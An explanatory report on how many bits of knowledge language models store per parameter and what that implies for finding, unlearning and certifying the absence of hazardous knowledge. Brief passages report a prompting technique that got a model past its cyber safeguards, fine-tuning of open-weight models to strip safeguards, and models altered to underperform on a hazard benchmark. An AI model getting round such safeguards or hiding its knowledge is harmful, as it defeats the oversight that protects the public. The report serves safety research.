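# Knowledge density per parameter and what it means for auditing dangerous knowledge

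## Why auditors care how densely a model stores knowledge

A large language model is a program that continues text by running its input through a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. These numbers hold whatever the model has retained from its training about chemistry, French grammar or the birthdays of film directors. Knowledge density is the amount of retained knowledge, in bits, divided by the number of parameters. It matters for efficiency because it determines how large a model has to be to hold a given body of facts. It may also matter for safety, because some of what models retain could help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Auditors who inspect models for such knowledge want to know whether higher density makes it harder to find, remove or confirm absent.

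### Parameters, training and bits

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts each next word in a passage from the words before it, and a computer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). That is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far too many for the parameters to hold a copy of the text, so they hold only part of it, in compressed form. Engineers don't choose where in the parameters a fact is stored, and they have no index for finding it.

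Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline certain requests. Anyone else who has the parameters can use it to undo this training. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls a model's weights open when the developer offers the trained parameters for download, so that other people can run the model on their own machines. With a closed model, users send text to the company's servers and get text back, but the company does not release the parameters.

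A bit is the information needed to settle one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or 3 bits, and picking one of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and defined a piece of knowledge as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as a person, "birth city" and a town. They drew each birth city evenly from a list of 200, so a birth city carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A birth date (67,200 options) carries 16.0 bits, a university (300) 8.2, a field of study (100) 6.6 and an employer (263) 8.0.

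Each biography also gives the city where the person works, but this adds no bits, because a count of bits covers only what a model could not derive from the rest of what it stores. The city is always the one where the employer has its headquarters, so a model that has stored the employers and their headquarters can derive it. One invented person therefore takes a little under 47 bits, leaving aside the name and the pronoun.

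Allen-Zhu and Li could do this arithmetic because they had generated the data themselves. Real knowledge is much harder to count. Nobody can say how many bits a chemistry textbook contains, and it is even harder to measure procedural knowledge, meaning the steps of a task, their order, and what to do when one goes wrong.

### Hazardous knowledge and how to test for it

For an auditor, hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Developers already take precautions in case their models contain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

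Dangerous knowledge has no clear boundary, because much of the relevant science is dual-use, with the same facts useful to both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a critique aimed at policymakers as well as researchers, gives the example of high-school chemistry. A model could derive some dangerous conclusions from it, but removing all of it to prevent this would probably go too far.

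A public test on how to make a weapon would also teach people how to make one, so researchers test for hazardous knowledge with proxy benchmarks, which are sets of questions on knowledge adjacent to the hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The paper sorts knowledge into three levels, with general science at the bottom, specialist knowledge in the middle and the hazard itself at the top. WMDP tests the middle level, with questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazard. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material before release.

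The questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a paper on whether models can resist training, gives 3,668 for the public dataset, so scores from different papers may not be based on exactly the same questions.

Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They don't take a high score to mean that a model is necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it has stored into a working sequence of steps. Their caution about high scores seems right, but their reading of low scores holds only if the questions cover the field well enough and the model is answering as well as it can. A model that developers have altered to answer biology questions badly can score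 near 25% while still storing a good deal of biology in its weights.

### One model behind two sets of safeguards

In practice, developers mostly restrict access to hazardous knowledge rather than remove it from their models. On June 9, 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, and Anthropic (2026) calls them "two configurations" of it in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release.

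Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in the safeguards around the model. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they detect a cybersecurity request, or almost anything in biology and chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic released Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected life scientists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones still on. What a user can get out of the model therefore depends on their account, but the knowledge is in the weights either way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the November versions, again describes one underlying model with vetted access to the less restricted form.

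Safeguards of this kind can fail. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes how researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's tests later showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the episode is poor evidence that anything uniquely dangerous got out. It better illustrates how much a company can do while it alone holds the parameters. After the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and restored the service on July 1, all without needing to know where in the weights the knowledge was.

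A model's developer can't switch it off once others have downloaded the weights, and whoever runs it decides which classifiers, if any, to use with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix for an open-weight model works only if the developers who build on the model choose to install it.

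*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best closed ones at only several months. If that holds, access control on a closed model works for a limited time before similar abilities appear in weights that anyone can download. Under the definition of "dual-use foundation models" already used by the NTIA, a US government agency, a model can qualify even if its provider ships it with technical safeguards.

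### Finding, removing and certifying

What the weights contain matters a lot for an open-weight model. The auditor may be the developer's safety team, a government institute or an outside evaluator, and may have any of three tasks.

Finding a piece of knowledge means establishing that it is present in the model and, if possible, where. Showing that it is present can be easy, since one correct, detailed answer that the model could not have guessed is enough. Localizing it, which means identifying the parameters that hold it, is much harder.

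Removing knowledge means changing the model so that it no longer has that knowledge but keeps everything else. Researchers call the attempt unlearning, and they judge a method on both the knowledge to be lost (the forget set) and the knowledge to be kept (the retain set). *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) distinguishes unlearning from ordinary fine-tuning, which may only suppress a behaviour and often damages unrelated abilities. Suppression and removal can look identical from outside because the model stops giving the answer in both cases, but after suppression the information is still in the weights, where someone could recover it.

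An auditor who certifies that a model lacks dangerous knowledge is vouching that no phrasing of any question could draw it out and, for an open-weight model, that no fine-tuning run within an attacker's budget could either. A search that finds nothing supports that claim but doesn't prove it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in privacy law, where statutes treat deletion as a yes-or-no matter but the available checks give only probabilities. It says effective unlearning requires accurate identification, unrecoverable removal and comprehensive evaluation, and describes all three as significant unsolved problems.

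Locating knowledge in a model, removing it and certifying its absence are more independent tasks than they look. Many unlearning methods train the model to make worse predictions on documents about the unwanted subject, without locating the parameters responsible. An auditor can also find knowledge without being able to remove it, and a developer might have good grounds for certifying that knowledge is absent without having looked inside the model.

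### The argument from density

The worry about dense storage ties these tasks together in four steps:

1. Models store a great deal of knowledge per parameter.
2. Storage that dense makes different items share the same weights.
3. Sharing makes any one item hard to find and costly to remove.
4. Nobody can therefore certify that a hazardous item is absent.

Each step can fail on its own.

Step 1 has the firmest numbers, about 2 bits per parameter for usable facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments and about 3.6 for random data in those of Morris and colleagues. But both figures are for capacity, the most a model can store, and come from models that the researchers filled on purpose. A commercial model may hold much less about any particular subject, especially one that is rare in its training text, as detailed hazardous knowledge presumably is.

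Step 2 moves from "full" to "mixed", but a full model could still store each subject in separate parameters. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) give some evidence that the amount of mixing can vary. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. For part of the training, which was longer for some models than others, they steered what the models learned from biology articles into a small reserved group of parameters. The longer this lasted, the more the models' internal representations of biology separated from those of other subjects. The experiment shows that model size and training text alone do not determine the degree of sharing, but it leaves open how density relates to sharing, because the team did not measure how many bits each model stored.

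Step 3 combines a claim about localization with one about entanglement, which Wybitul and colleagues keep separate. Localization concerns where knowledge is stored, and entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations, pathways or parameters. If hazardous knowledge occupied a small, well-mapped group of parameters that ordinary biology also depends on, it would be easy to find but hard to remove without damaging the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. If it were scattered over thousands of parameters that do nothing else, it would be hard to find, but a method that doesn't need to know its location could remove it with little damage to other knowledge. The idea that entanglement makes unlearning harder is an old one among people who study the insides of networks, but for years this part of step 3 rested on plausibility and indirect evidence. According to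 Wybitul and colleagues, nobody had tested the idea directly in a controlled experiment before they did so in 2026.

Step 4 would not follow even if the first three steps were true, because it assumes that certifying the absence of knowledge requires examining the weights. A developer who left hazardous documents out of the training data has a reason to expect the knowledge to be absent without reading any parameters. An evaluator can also train the model briefly on part of the supposedly missing subject and test whether it recovers the rest faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

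The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to density. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. The invented biographies give a small example. If every stored record of the city where each person works is deleted, but the records of employers and their headquarters remain, a model that can combine the two can still name the city. An auditor would find no separate record of where the person works in the weights, however neatly the other facts are stored.

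## How many bits of knowledge a parameter can hold

Step 1 of the density argument is that models store a great deal of knowledge per parameter. It rests mostly on Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter and Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6. Later studies have produced other figures, so it matters what each one measures.

### Counting facts in invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li generated datasets of biographies, each covering between 10,000 and 20 million people. They wrote each biography by filling in sentence templates, chosen from 50 for every attribute, and shuffling the sentences, so that the same text rarely appeared twice in training. They trained models from scratch on only these biographies. Most of the models were versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network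 behind nearly all large language models. Transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between the words of a passage, with feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process each word separately.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated how much a model had stored from its loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the text that actually came next. In bits, the loss is 0 if the model gave the correct word a probability of 1, 1 if it gave one half, and 2 if it gave one quarter. They added up the loss only over words that carry knowledge, such as a birth city, and left out phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from", which carry no information about the person.

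With losses in bits, their formula for the bits stored per parameter is

*R* = *N* × [(log₂ *N*₀ − *a*) + (log₂ *S*₀ − *b*)] / *P*

Here *N* is the number of people, *P* is the number of parameters, *N*₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses *a* and *b* are the average loss on a name and on one person's full set of attributes. Each inner bracket is the uncertainty before training minus the uncertainty remaining afterward. The term log₂ *S*₀ is 47.6 bits, which is the earlier count of a little under 47 plus 1 bit for the pronoun.

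A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over all possibilities, so both brackets are zero. A perfect model has no loss on the attributes and gets the full 47.6 bits. It still has some loss on names, because it can't tell at the start of a biography which person it will describe. With 100,000 people this loss is at least log₂ 100,000, or 16.61 bits, compared with 27.25 for an untrained model. The perfect model therefore gets about 10.6 bits for each name and 58.2 bits for each person in total, or about 5.8 million bits for the whole dataset. A model that partly knows an attribute gets some of the bits for it. If it gives the right birth city a probability of one half, its loss there is 1 bit, and it gets 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

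Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that a model can't do well on this measure unless its parameters hold that many bits. The core of the proof is a counting argument. If training can leave the parameters in at most 2ᴮ states, the model can reproduce at most 2ᴮ datasets. A model that must be able to reproduce any one of 2ᴮ equally likely datasets therefore needs at least *B* bits of parameters. Their theorem extends this to models that make mistakes. It holds on average over randomly generated datasets rather than for each one, because a programmer could write any single fixed dataset into the code of a model with no parameters.

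At 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models reached at least 2 bits per parameter for every size of dataset, and no model got above 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When a dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it, so the 100,000 people above would fit into roughly 3.2 million parameters. The 2-bit figure was only slightly lower when another language model rewrote each biography in 40 more natural versions. It also held when the team replaced the biographies with artificial ID codes of widely varying length and vocabulary.

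At 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and mixing in useless text can lower it much further. The team tested models with at most about half a billion parameters, and one of the larger runs at 1,000 exposures took 8.5 days on 64 A100 processors. Their statement that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits is therefore an extrapolation.

The models could also answer questions about the facts they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birthday of...?") and then asked about the other half. The models could answer almost as much as they could complete from the original text. Performance dropped, by a factor of about 1.2, only in models right at the limit of their capacity. Answering questions depended on varied wording in the training text. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li had trained models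 on one fixed text per person, and those models could complete the texts but answer almost no questions about the people. An evaluator who relied on questions would have concluded that such a model knew almost nothing about people whose details were in its weights.

### Architecture and precision

At 1,000 exposures, a network's design hardly affected how much it stored per parameter. Models built like Llama and Mistral, two families of open-weight models, stored about as much as GPT-2. So did a GPT-2 with all its feed-forward layers removed, which shows that attention layers can store facts too. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs, and more than 1.5 times as much as the version without feed-forward layers. The team traced the Llama and Mistral gap to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train.

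More computation with the same parameters doesn't increase how much a model stores either. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes models that run their input through the same 11 layers once, four times or eight times. On the same kind of biographies, at 350 exposures, all three stored the same number of bits.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each word through only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li built one with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. It stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary model, counting all its parameters (1.5 times less at 100 exposures). An estimate of what such a model could hold should therefore start from its total parameter count, not the much smaller active count that developers often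 emphasise.

Quantization means storing each parameter with fewer bits, usually so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models with 16-bit numbers and rounded them afterwards. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) had a negligible effect, even on models filled to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which is a quarter of the theoretical maximum for 8-bit numbers. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Four bits is still twice as much room as the facts needed, so the loss probably came from the rounding method, and they suggest that quantizing during training might avoid it.

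They also observed that a nearly full model with *L* layers could lose much more than 1/*L* of its knowledge when they removed its last layer. They compare this to a safe with a combination lock, and infer that the model does not store facts in individual layers. This is only suggestive evidence for step 2 of the density argument, the claim that dense storage makes items share weights. They give no figures for the loss, and removing a layer can also break a model's ability to read out facts stored elsewhere.

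### Memorization as compression

Morris and colleagues started from data compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to shorten a text, and the compressed file takes about as many bits as the model's loss on that text. If the model has memorized the text, the file shrinks to almost nothing. The number of bits saved therefore measures how much information the model holds about the text.

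A model can compress text it was not trained on because it has learned how English works, so compression alone does not show memorization. A model that can do arithmetic, for example, will predict the value of 2¹⁰⁰ whether or not that calculation was in its training data. Morris and colleagues therefore separate generalization, what a model has learned about the process that produced the data, from "unintended memorization", what it retains about the particular examples. In practice, they estimate unintended memorization by subtracting what a reference model can already predict.

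To measure capacity, the researchers used data with no patterns to generalize from. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits and each 64-token sequence carried 704. They trained GPT-2-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The models memorized small sets completely. Beyond a certain set size, the total number of bits memorized stopped rising, and the researchers took the highest total as each model's capacity.

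Capacity rose almost linearly with the number of parameters. Models trained in bf16, a 16-bit number format, averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, and those trained in fp32, which uses 32 bits, averaged 3.83. Doubling the precision increased capacity by only about 9%. Individual bf16 models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. These are lower limits, because training may not find the best way to store the data. The ICML conference version, *How much can language models memorize?* (2026), also gives about 3.6. Researchers have since measured the capacity of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them.

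Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text to see what happens when a model is full and there is still something general to learn. At first the models memorized individual passages. As the dataset grew close to their capacity, their predictions on new text got worse. Once the data exceeded their capacity, unintended memorization fell and those predictions improved, a pattern known as double descent. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples. This would support step 2, because lack of space would then cause sharing, but they infer it from the losses and did not look for shared weights.

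Stored text is also harder to identify in a full model. Morris and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether the models continued them word for word. Models trained on very little data did so for every passage. Models trained on a great deal of data did so about as often for training passages as for passages they had never seen, so their successes came from good prediction and were not evidence of a stored copy. The team also tried to use the loss to tell whether a passage had been in the training data. Their results imply that this can't work for the average passage in current models, which train on more than 100 tokens per parameter, so an auditor could not use it to check whether a typical document had slipped into the training set.

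### Why 2 and 3.6 do not conflict

Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter from the losses of unquantized models and used quantization as a later check. Morris and colleagues, who call their own figure slightly larger, describe the earlier one as an estimate made through quantization, which isn't quite right. The figures differ because the two teams had the models store different things and used different rules for what counted as stored.

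In random strings, every token is new information, so a model has nothing else to learn. Biographies consist largely of ordinary English, which the model must also learn to predict but which the formula does not count. The models of Morris and colleagues also only had to continue a string in its original order, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's could answer a question about a person's birthday even when it was worded unlike anything in the biographies. This more flexible kind of storage probably takes more capacity, although neither paper isolates how much each difference contributes.

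*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and describes the later one as a refinement of the earlier. The range works as a rough guide, but 3.6 measures a different quantity from the one Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so it does not improve on their estimate. Their figure of 2 is the one to use for facts that a user could ask about, while 3.6 is safer for estimating the most that a model could retain in any form, including text that no question would bring out.

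### How far the constant depends on the set-up

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the definition behind the figure of 3.5 bits per parameter and got 0.785, less than a quarter as much. This suggests that 3.5 is not a fixed property of transformers. They needed a capacity figure for their own models to study why some models memorize their training examples long before they learn the general rule.

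Their set-up differed in several ways. The models were tiny, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example was four random tokens followed by one random label, and only the label counted, so the model had to recognise a particular combination of four tokens to gain at most 6.8 bits. They also used two common techniques that limit memorization. Dropout switches off a random fifth of certain internal values at each training step, and weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. The weight decay was set very high. Song and Ye do not separate the effects of these choices or offer 0.785 as a general constant, but within their set-up, capacity still grew almost linearly with the number of parameters.

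Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, also found that the number of memorized bits grows linearly with parameter count, but with a different slope. They trained models on random sequences of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often than others. They credited a model with all 100 bits of a sequence once it predicted 90% of the digits correctly. This gave about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 for twelve-layer models. They warn that the threshold, the optimizer and the sampling could all shift these estimates.

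Their experiments also suggest that 1,000 exposures is not a fixed requirement. Larger models needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence. When the team replaced all the sequences with new ones halfway through training, the models learned the second set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single exposure. The models were small and the sequences were meaningless strings, but the result makes it risky to assume that a commercial model cannot retain a document that appeared only a few times in its training data.

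In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge, disputing that the number of facts a model can hold grows in proportion to its number of parameters. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, allowing up to 40,000 exposures and tuning the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. The width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A network with 4,617 parameters was enough for 49,920 facts.

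That count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. Basareh and colleagues gave each person or thing in their data its own word, so the table grew with the dataset. At 49,920 facts, the vocabulary had 16,643 entries of 19 numbers each, or about 316,000 parameters, which is 99% of the total. The facts contained about 700,000 bits, or about 2.2 for each of the model's 321,000 parameters. Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. When they shrank the vocabulary in a test with 9,216 facts, the width required rose from 6 to about 46. Their result shows that it matters which parameters are counted, and it supports Allen-Zhu and Li's figure when all of them are included. It also suggests that training far beyond 1,000 exposures gains little.

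Basareh and colleagues found that models saved storage space when the facts followed a pattern. For example, if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A, so a model that has learned this rule doesn't need to store both facts. Their models used such patterns only when the training settings were well tuned.

| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
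| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one word per entity, larger datasets | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings, 16-bit training | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings, 32-bit training | 3.83 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings, 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | 0.785 |

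### Why storage grows with the number of parameters

The number of bits per parameter varies, but capacity repeatedly grows nearly linearly with parameter count, and there is a good theoretical explanation for this. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) models a transformer layer as an associative memory, which returns a stored answer when it receives the matching key. Inside a network, the key ("France") and the answer ("Paris") are both vectors, or lists of *d* numbers. The simplest associative memory is a *d* × *d* grid of parameters.

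Storing a fact means multiplying every number in its answer vector by every number in its key vector and adding the resulting *d* × *d* products to the grid. Every fact is added to the same grid, so multiplying the grid by one fact's key gives the right answer plus some interference from every other stored fact. The interference from each fact is proportional to how much its key overlaps with the key being looked up.

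The capacity follows from the size of this interference. Two random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*. The interference from each stored fact is the product of two such overlaps, one between keys and one between answers, so each fact adds only about 1/*d* to the score of a given wrong answer. Some of these contributions are positive and some negative, so *N* of them add up to about √*N*/*d*. The right answer scores 1, so it stands out as long as *N* is well below *d*², the number of parameters in the grid.

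For example, when *d* = 1,000, the grid has a million parameters. If it stores 10,000 facts, the typical interference is about a tenth of the signal. If all the keys had to be at right angles to one another, so that they did not interfere, the grid could store only 1,000 facts. It can store more because it tolerates overlap between keys. Each parameter helps store every fact. Step 2 of the density argument is true, at least in this simple model.

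Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for feed-forward layers and for a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The transformer can recall every fact if the number of either its attention parameters or its feed-forward parameters is roughly proportional to the number of facts. In their experiments, models could make up for fewer parameters of one kind with more of the other. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a GPT-2 without feed-forward layers lost no capacity.

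The number of facts a model can store grows almost linearly with its parameter count, but not quite, because each fact takes slightly more bits as the number of possible answers rises. Picking one of *M* answers takes log₂ *M* bits, so no method can store *N* random facts in fewer than *N* log₂ *M* bits. Theorists know ways to store *N* facts with only about √*N* parameters, but Nichani and colleagues point out that each parameter must then hold about √*N* bits. The total number of bits is no smaller, and ordinary training at limited precision could not find such a solution.

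Nichani and colleagues' construction was still much less efficient than trained layers. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) calculated the weights of feed-forward layers directly from lists of facts and needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters. It also found a trade-off between how many facts a layer holds and how well the rest of a transformer can use them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then gave a simpler construction and an explanation of the trade-off.

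A layer counts as storing a fact, as they put it in a blog post, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), if its output for a key matches the right answer better than any other. The margin is the amount by which the right answer wins. For *F* facts in a layer with *m* internal units and vectors of length *d*, Garcia and colleagues show that with random keys and answers the margin is at least

1 − *C* √(*F* log *F* / (*md*))

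where *C* is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. The number of parameters is proportional to *md*, so keeping the margin steady requires parameters in proportion to *F* log *F*. Up to a constant factor, this is the minimum that counting bits allows.

An isolated feed-forward layer needs only a margin above zero to recall its facts. Inside a transformer it needs a wider margin, because the attention layer passes it a slightly noisy key. Garcia and colleagues put trained feed-forward layers into a transformer and found that its accuracy lagged until the margin was clearly above zero, even though the layers already held all the facts. This may partly explain why usable facts take more room than random strings.

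These constructions show that transformers can store facts at the observed rate, but training might produce a different arrangement. Some evidence suggests that it produces a similar one. After Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences in the training data, their one-layer models forgot the original set. When the team restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights, the models could again recall part of that set. At least in these small models, much of the stored content was in the feed-forward layers.

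### Illustration: a manual in a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters has stored a technical manual of 25,000 words. At six characters per word, including the space, the manual is 150,000 characters long. English contains roughly 1 bit of information per character, because a good predictor can guess most letters from the ones before, so the manual contains about 150,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can hold 14 billion bits. The manual would take up about 0.001% of that, or the capacity of 75,000 parameters.

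The calculation assumes that the 2-bit figure holds for models 14 times larger than any Allen-Zhu and Li trained, and that every stored fact had 1,000 exposures. The share doubles to 0.002% at the rate for 100 exposures, and is about 0.003% in a model rounded to 4 bits. The 150,000 bits also cover the manual's exact wording, which someone who wants only the content would not need. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At that rate, under 0.7 bits per word, the manual would contain fewer than 17,000 bits. Their estimate is a guess about a different kind of text, but it suggests that 150,000 bits is too high. Neither figure includes the skill needed to carry out the manual's instructions.

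A model of this size therefore has enough room for a manual. An auditor could not detect one by measuring how full the model is, because an error of 0.1 bits per parameter, smaller than the spread between Allen-Zhu and Li's own models, amounts to 700 million bits, or more than 4,600 such manuals. The figure of 75,000 parameters is only the amount of storage the manual needs. In an associative memory like the one Nichani and colleagues describe, the manual would be spread thinly over a very large number of parameters that also hold other things.

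A model can have room for a manual without having stored it. The 8-billion-parameter example from Morris and colleagues is trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, so at 2 bits per parameter it has room for about a thousandth of a bit per training token. A manual that appears once competes for that space with everything else in the training data.

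## What real models store: rare facts and procedures

Any specialist subject is a tiny share of the text that commercial models train on. How much of the subject a model stores in its parameters depends on how often it appears in that text, what surrounds it and how large the model is. It also seems to depend on whether the subject consists of facts or skills.

### Competition from other text

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from the biographies whose storage they wanted to measure. The rest was "junk", biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the models to learn much about them. The useful biographies still had 100 exposures each, so training took eight times as long as it did without the junk. The models stored up to 20 times less about the useful people, or roughly 0.05 bits per parameter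 instead of 1.

Repeating the facts many more times made up for most of the loss. After 300 exposures amid junk, models still stored 3 times less than models that had seen the facts 100 times without junk. The gap shrank to 1.5 times after 600 exposures and 1.3 times after 1,000.

The content of the junk mattered more than its volume. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much about the people in the useful data as they had with no junk. The harm came from junk that kept introducing new details. The web has plenty of both kinds, since it repeats famous facts in many different wordings and also lists product serial numbers.

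Labelling the useful text removed most of the harm from junk text. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss of stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold. At 300 exposures, the models stored the labelled biographies as well as they stored biographies with 100 exposures and no junk. The models learned during training, without being told, that the token marked valuable text. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page to work the same way.

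This makes it hard to use document counts to estimate what a model has retained. A model can retain ten times as much from the same text, seen the same number of times, if the text carries a consistent label. A header repeated on every page of a specialist archive might have this effect without anyone intending it, though nobody has tested that for hazardous material.

### Thresholds for rare sources

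In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on mixtures of invented biographies and real web text, varying the share of tokens that came from biographies. A model got credit for a fact if it exactly completed a sentence about the person's birthplace, employer or other attribute.

The models learned almost nothing about the biographies until these made up a large enough share of the training tokens. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing about them at a 25% share, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only once the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, still had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share. When the share was held constant,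 accuracy also stayed near zero until the models reached a certain size, then rose quickly to above 60%.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model at a 20% share until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's results, by contrast, 1,000 exposures repaired most of the damage from junk. The kind of competing text may explain the difference. Their junk described random people who hardly ever reappeared, which a model can't learn to predict, so it probably slowed learning without taking up much lasting space. Web text always contains more that a model can learn, so it may keep competing with the biographies for capacity.

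Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a problem of packing a bag with limited room. Suppose a model has room for *M* bits, and its loss on web text falls as *M* grows, following the curve

*C* + *A* × *M*^(−α)

where *C*, *A* and α are constants. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the loss by *A*α × *M*^(−α−1), which gets smaller as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. One bit spent on a rare fact lowers the loss by *f*, the frequency with which that fact comes up in training. The lowest total loss comes from storing the fact only if *f* is larger than the return on web text. The threshold frequency is therefore proportional to

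1 / *M*^(α+1)

A fact just below the threshold gets no space, even if the model has enough capacity for the whole set of facts.

The prediction was fairly accurate. Gu and colleagues measured α as about 0.283, which implies that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.283. They then trained models on 10,000 biographies whose frequencies varied widely and found a power of 1.152. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Similarly, among released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could reliably recall facts from less popular Wikipedia pages. Gu and colleagues used a page's views to estimate how often its facts appear in training text.

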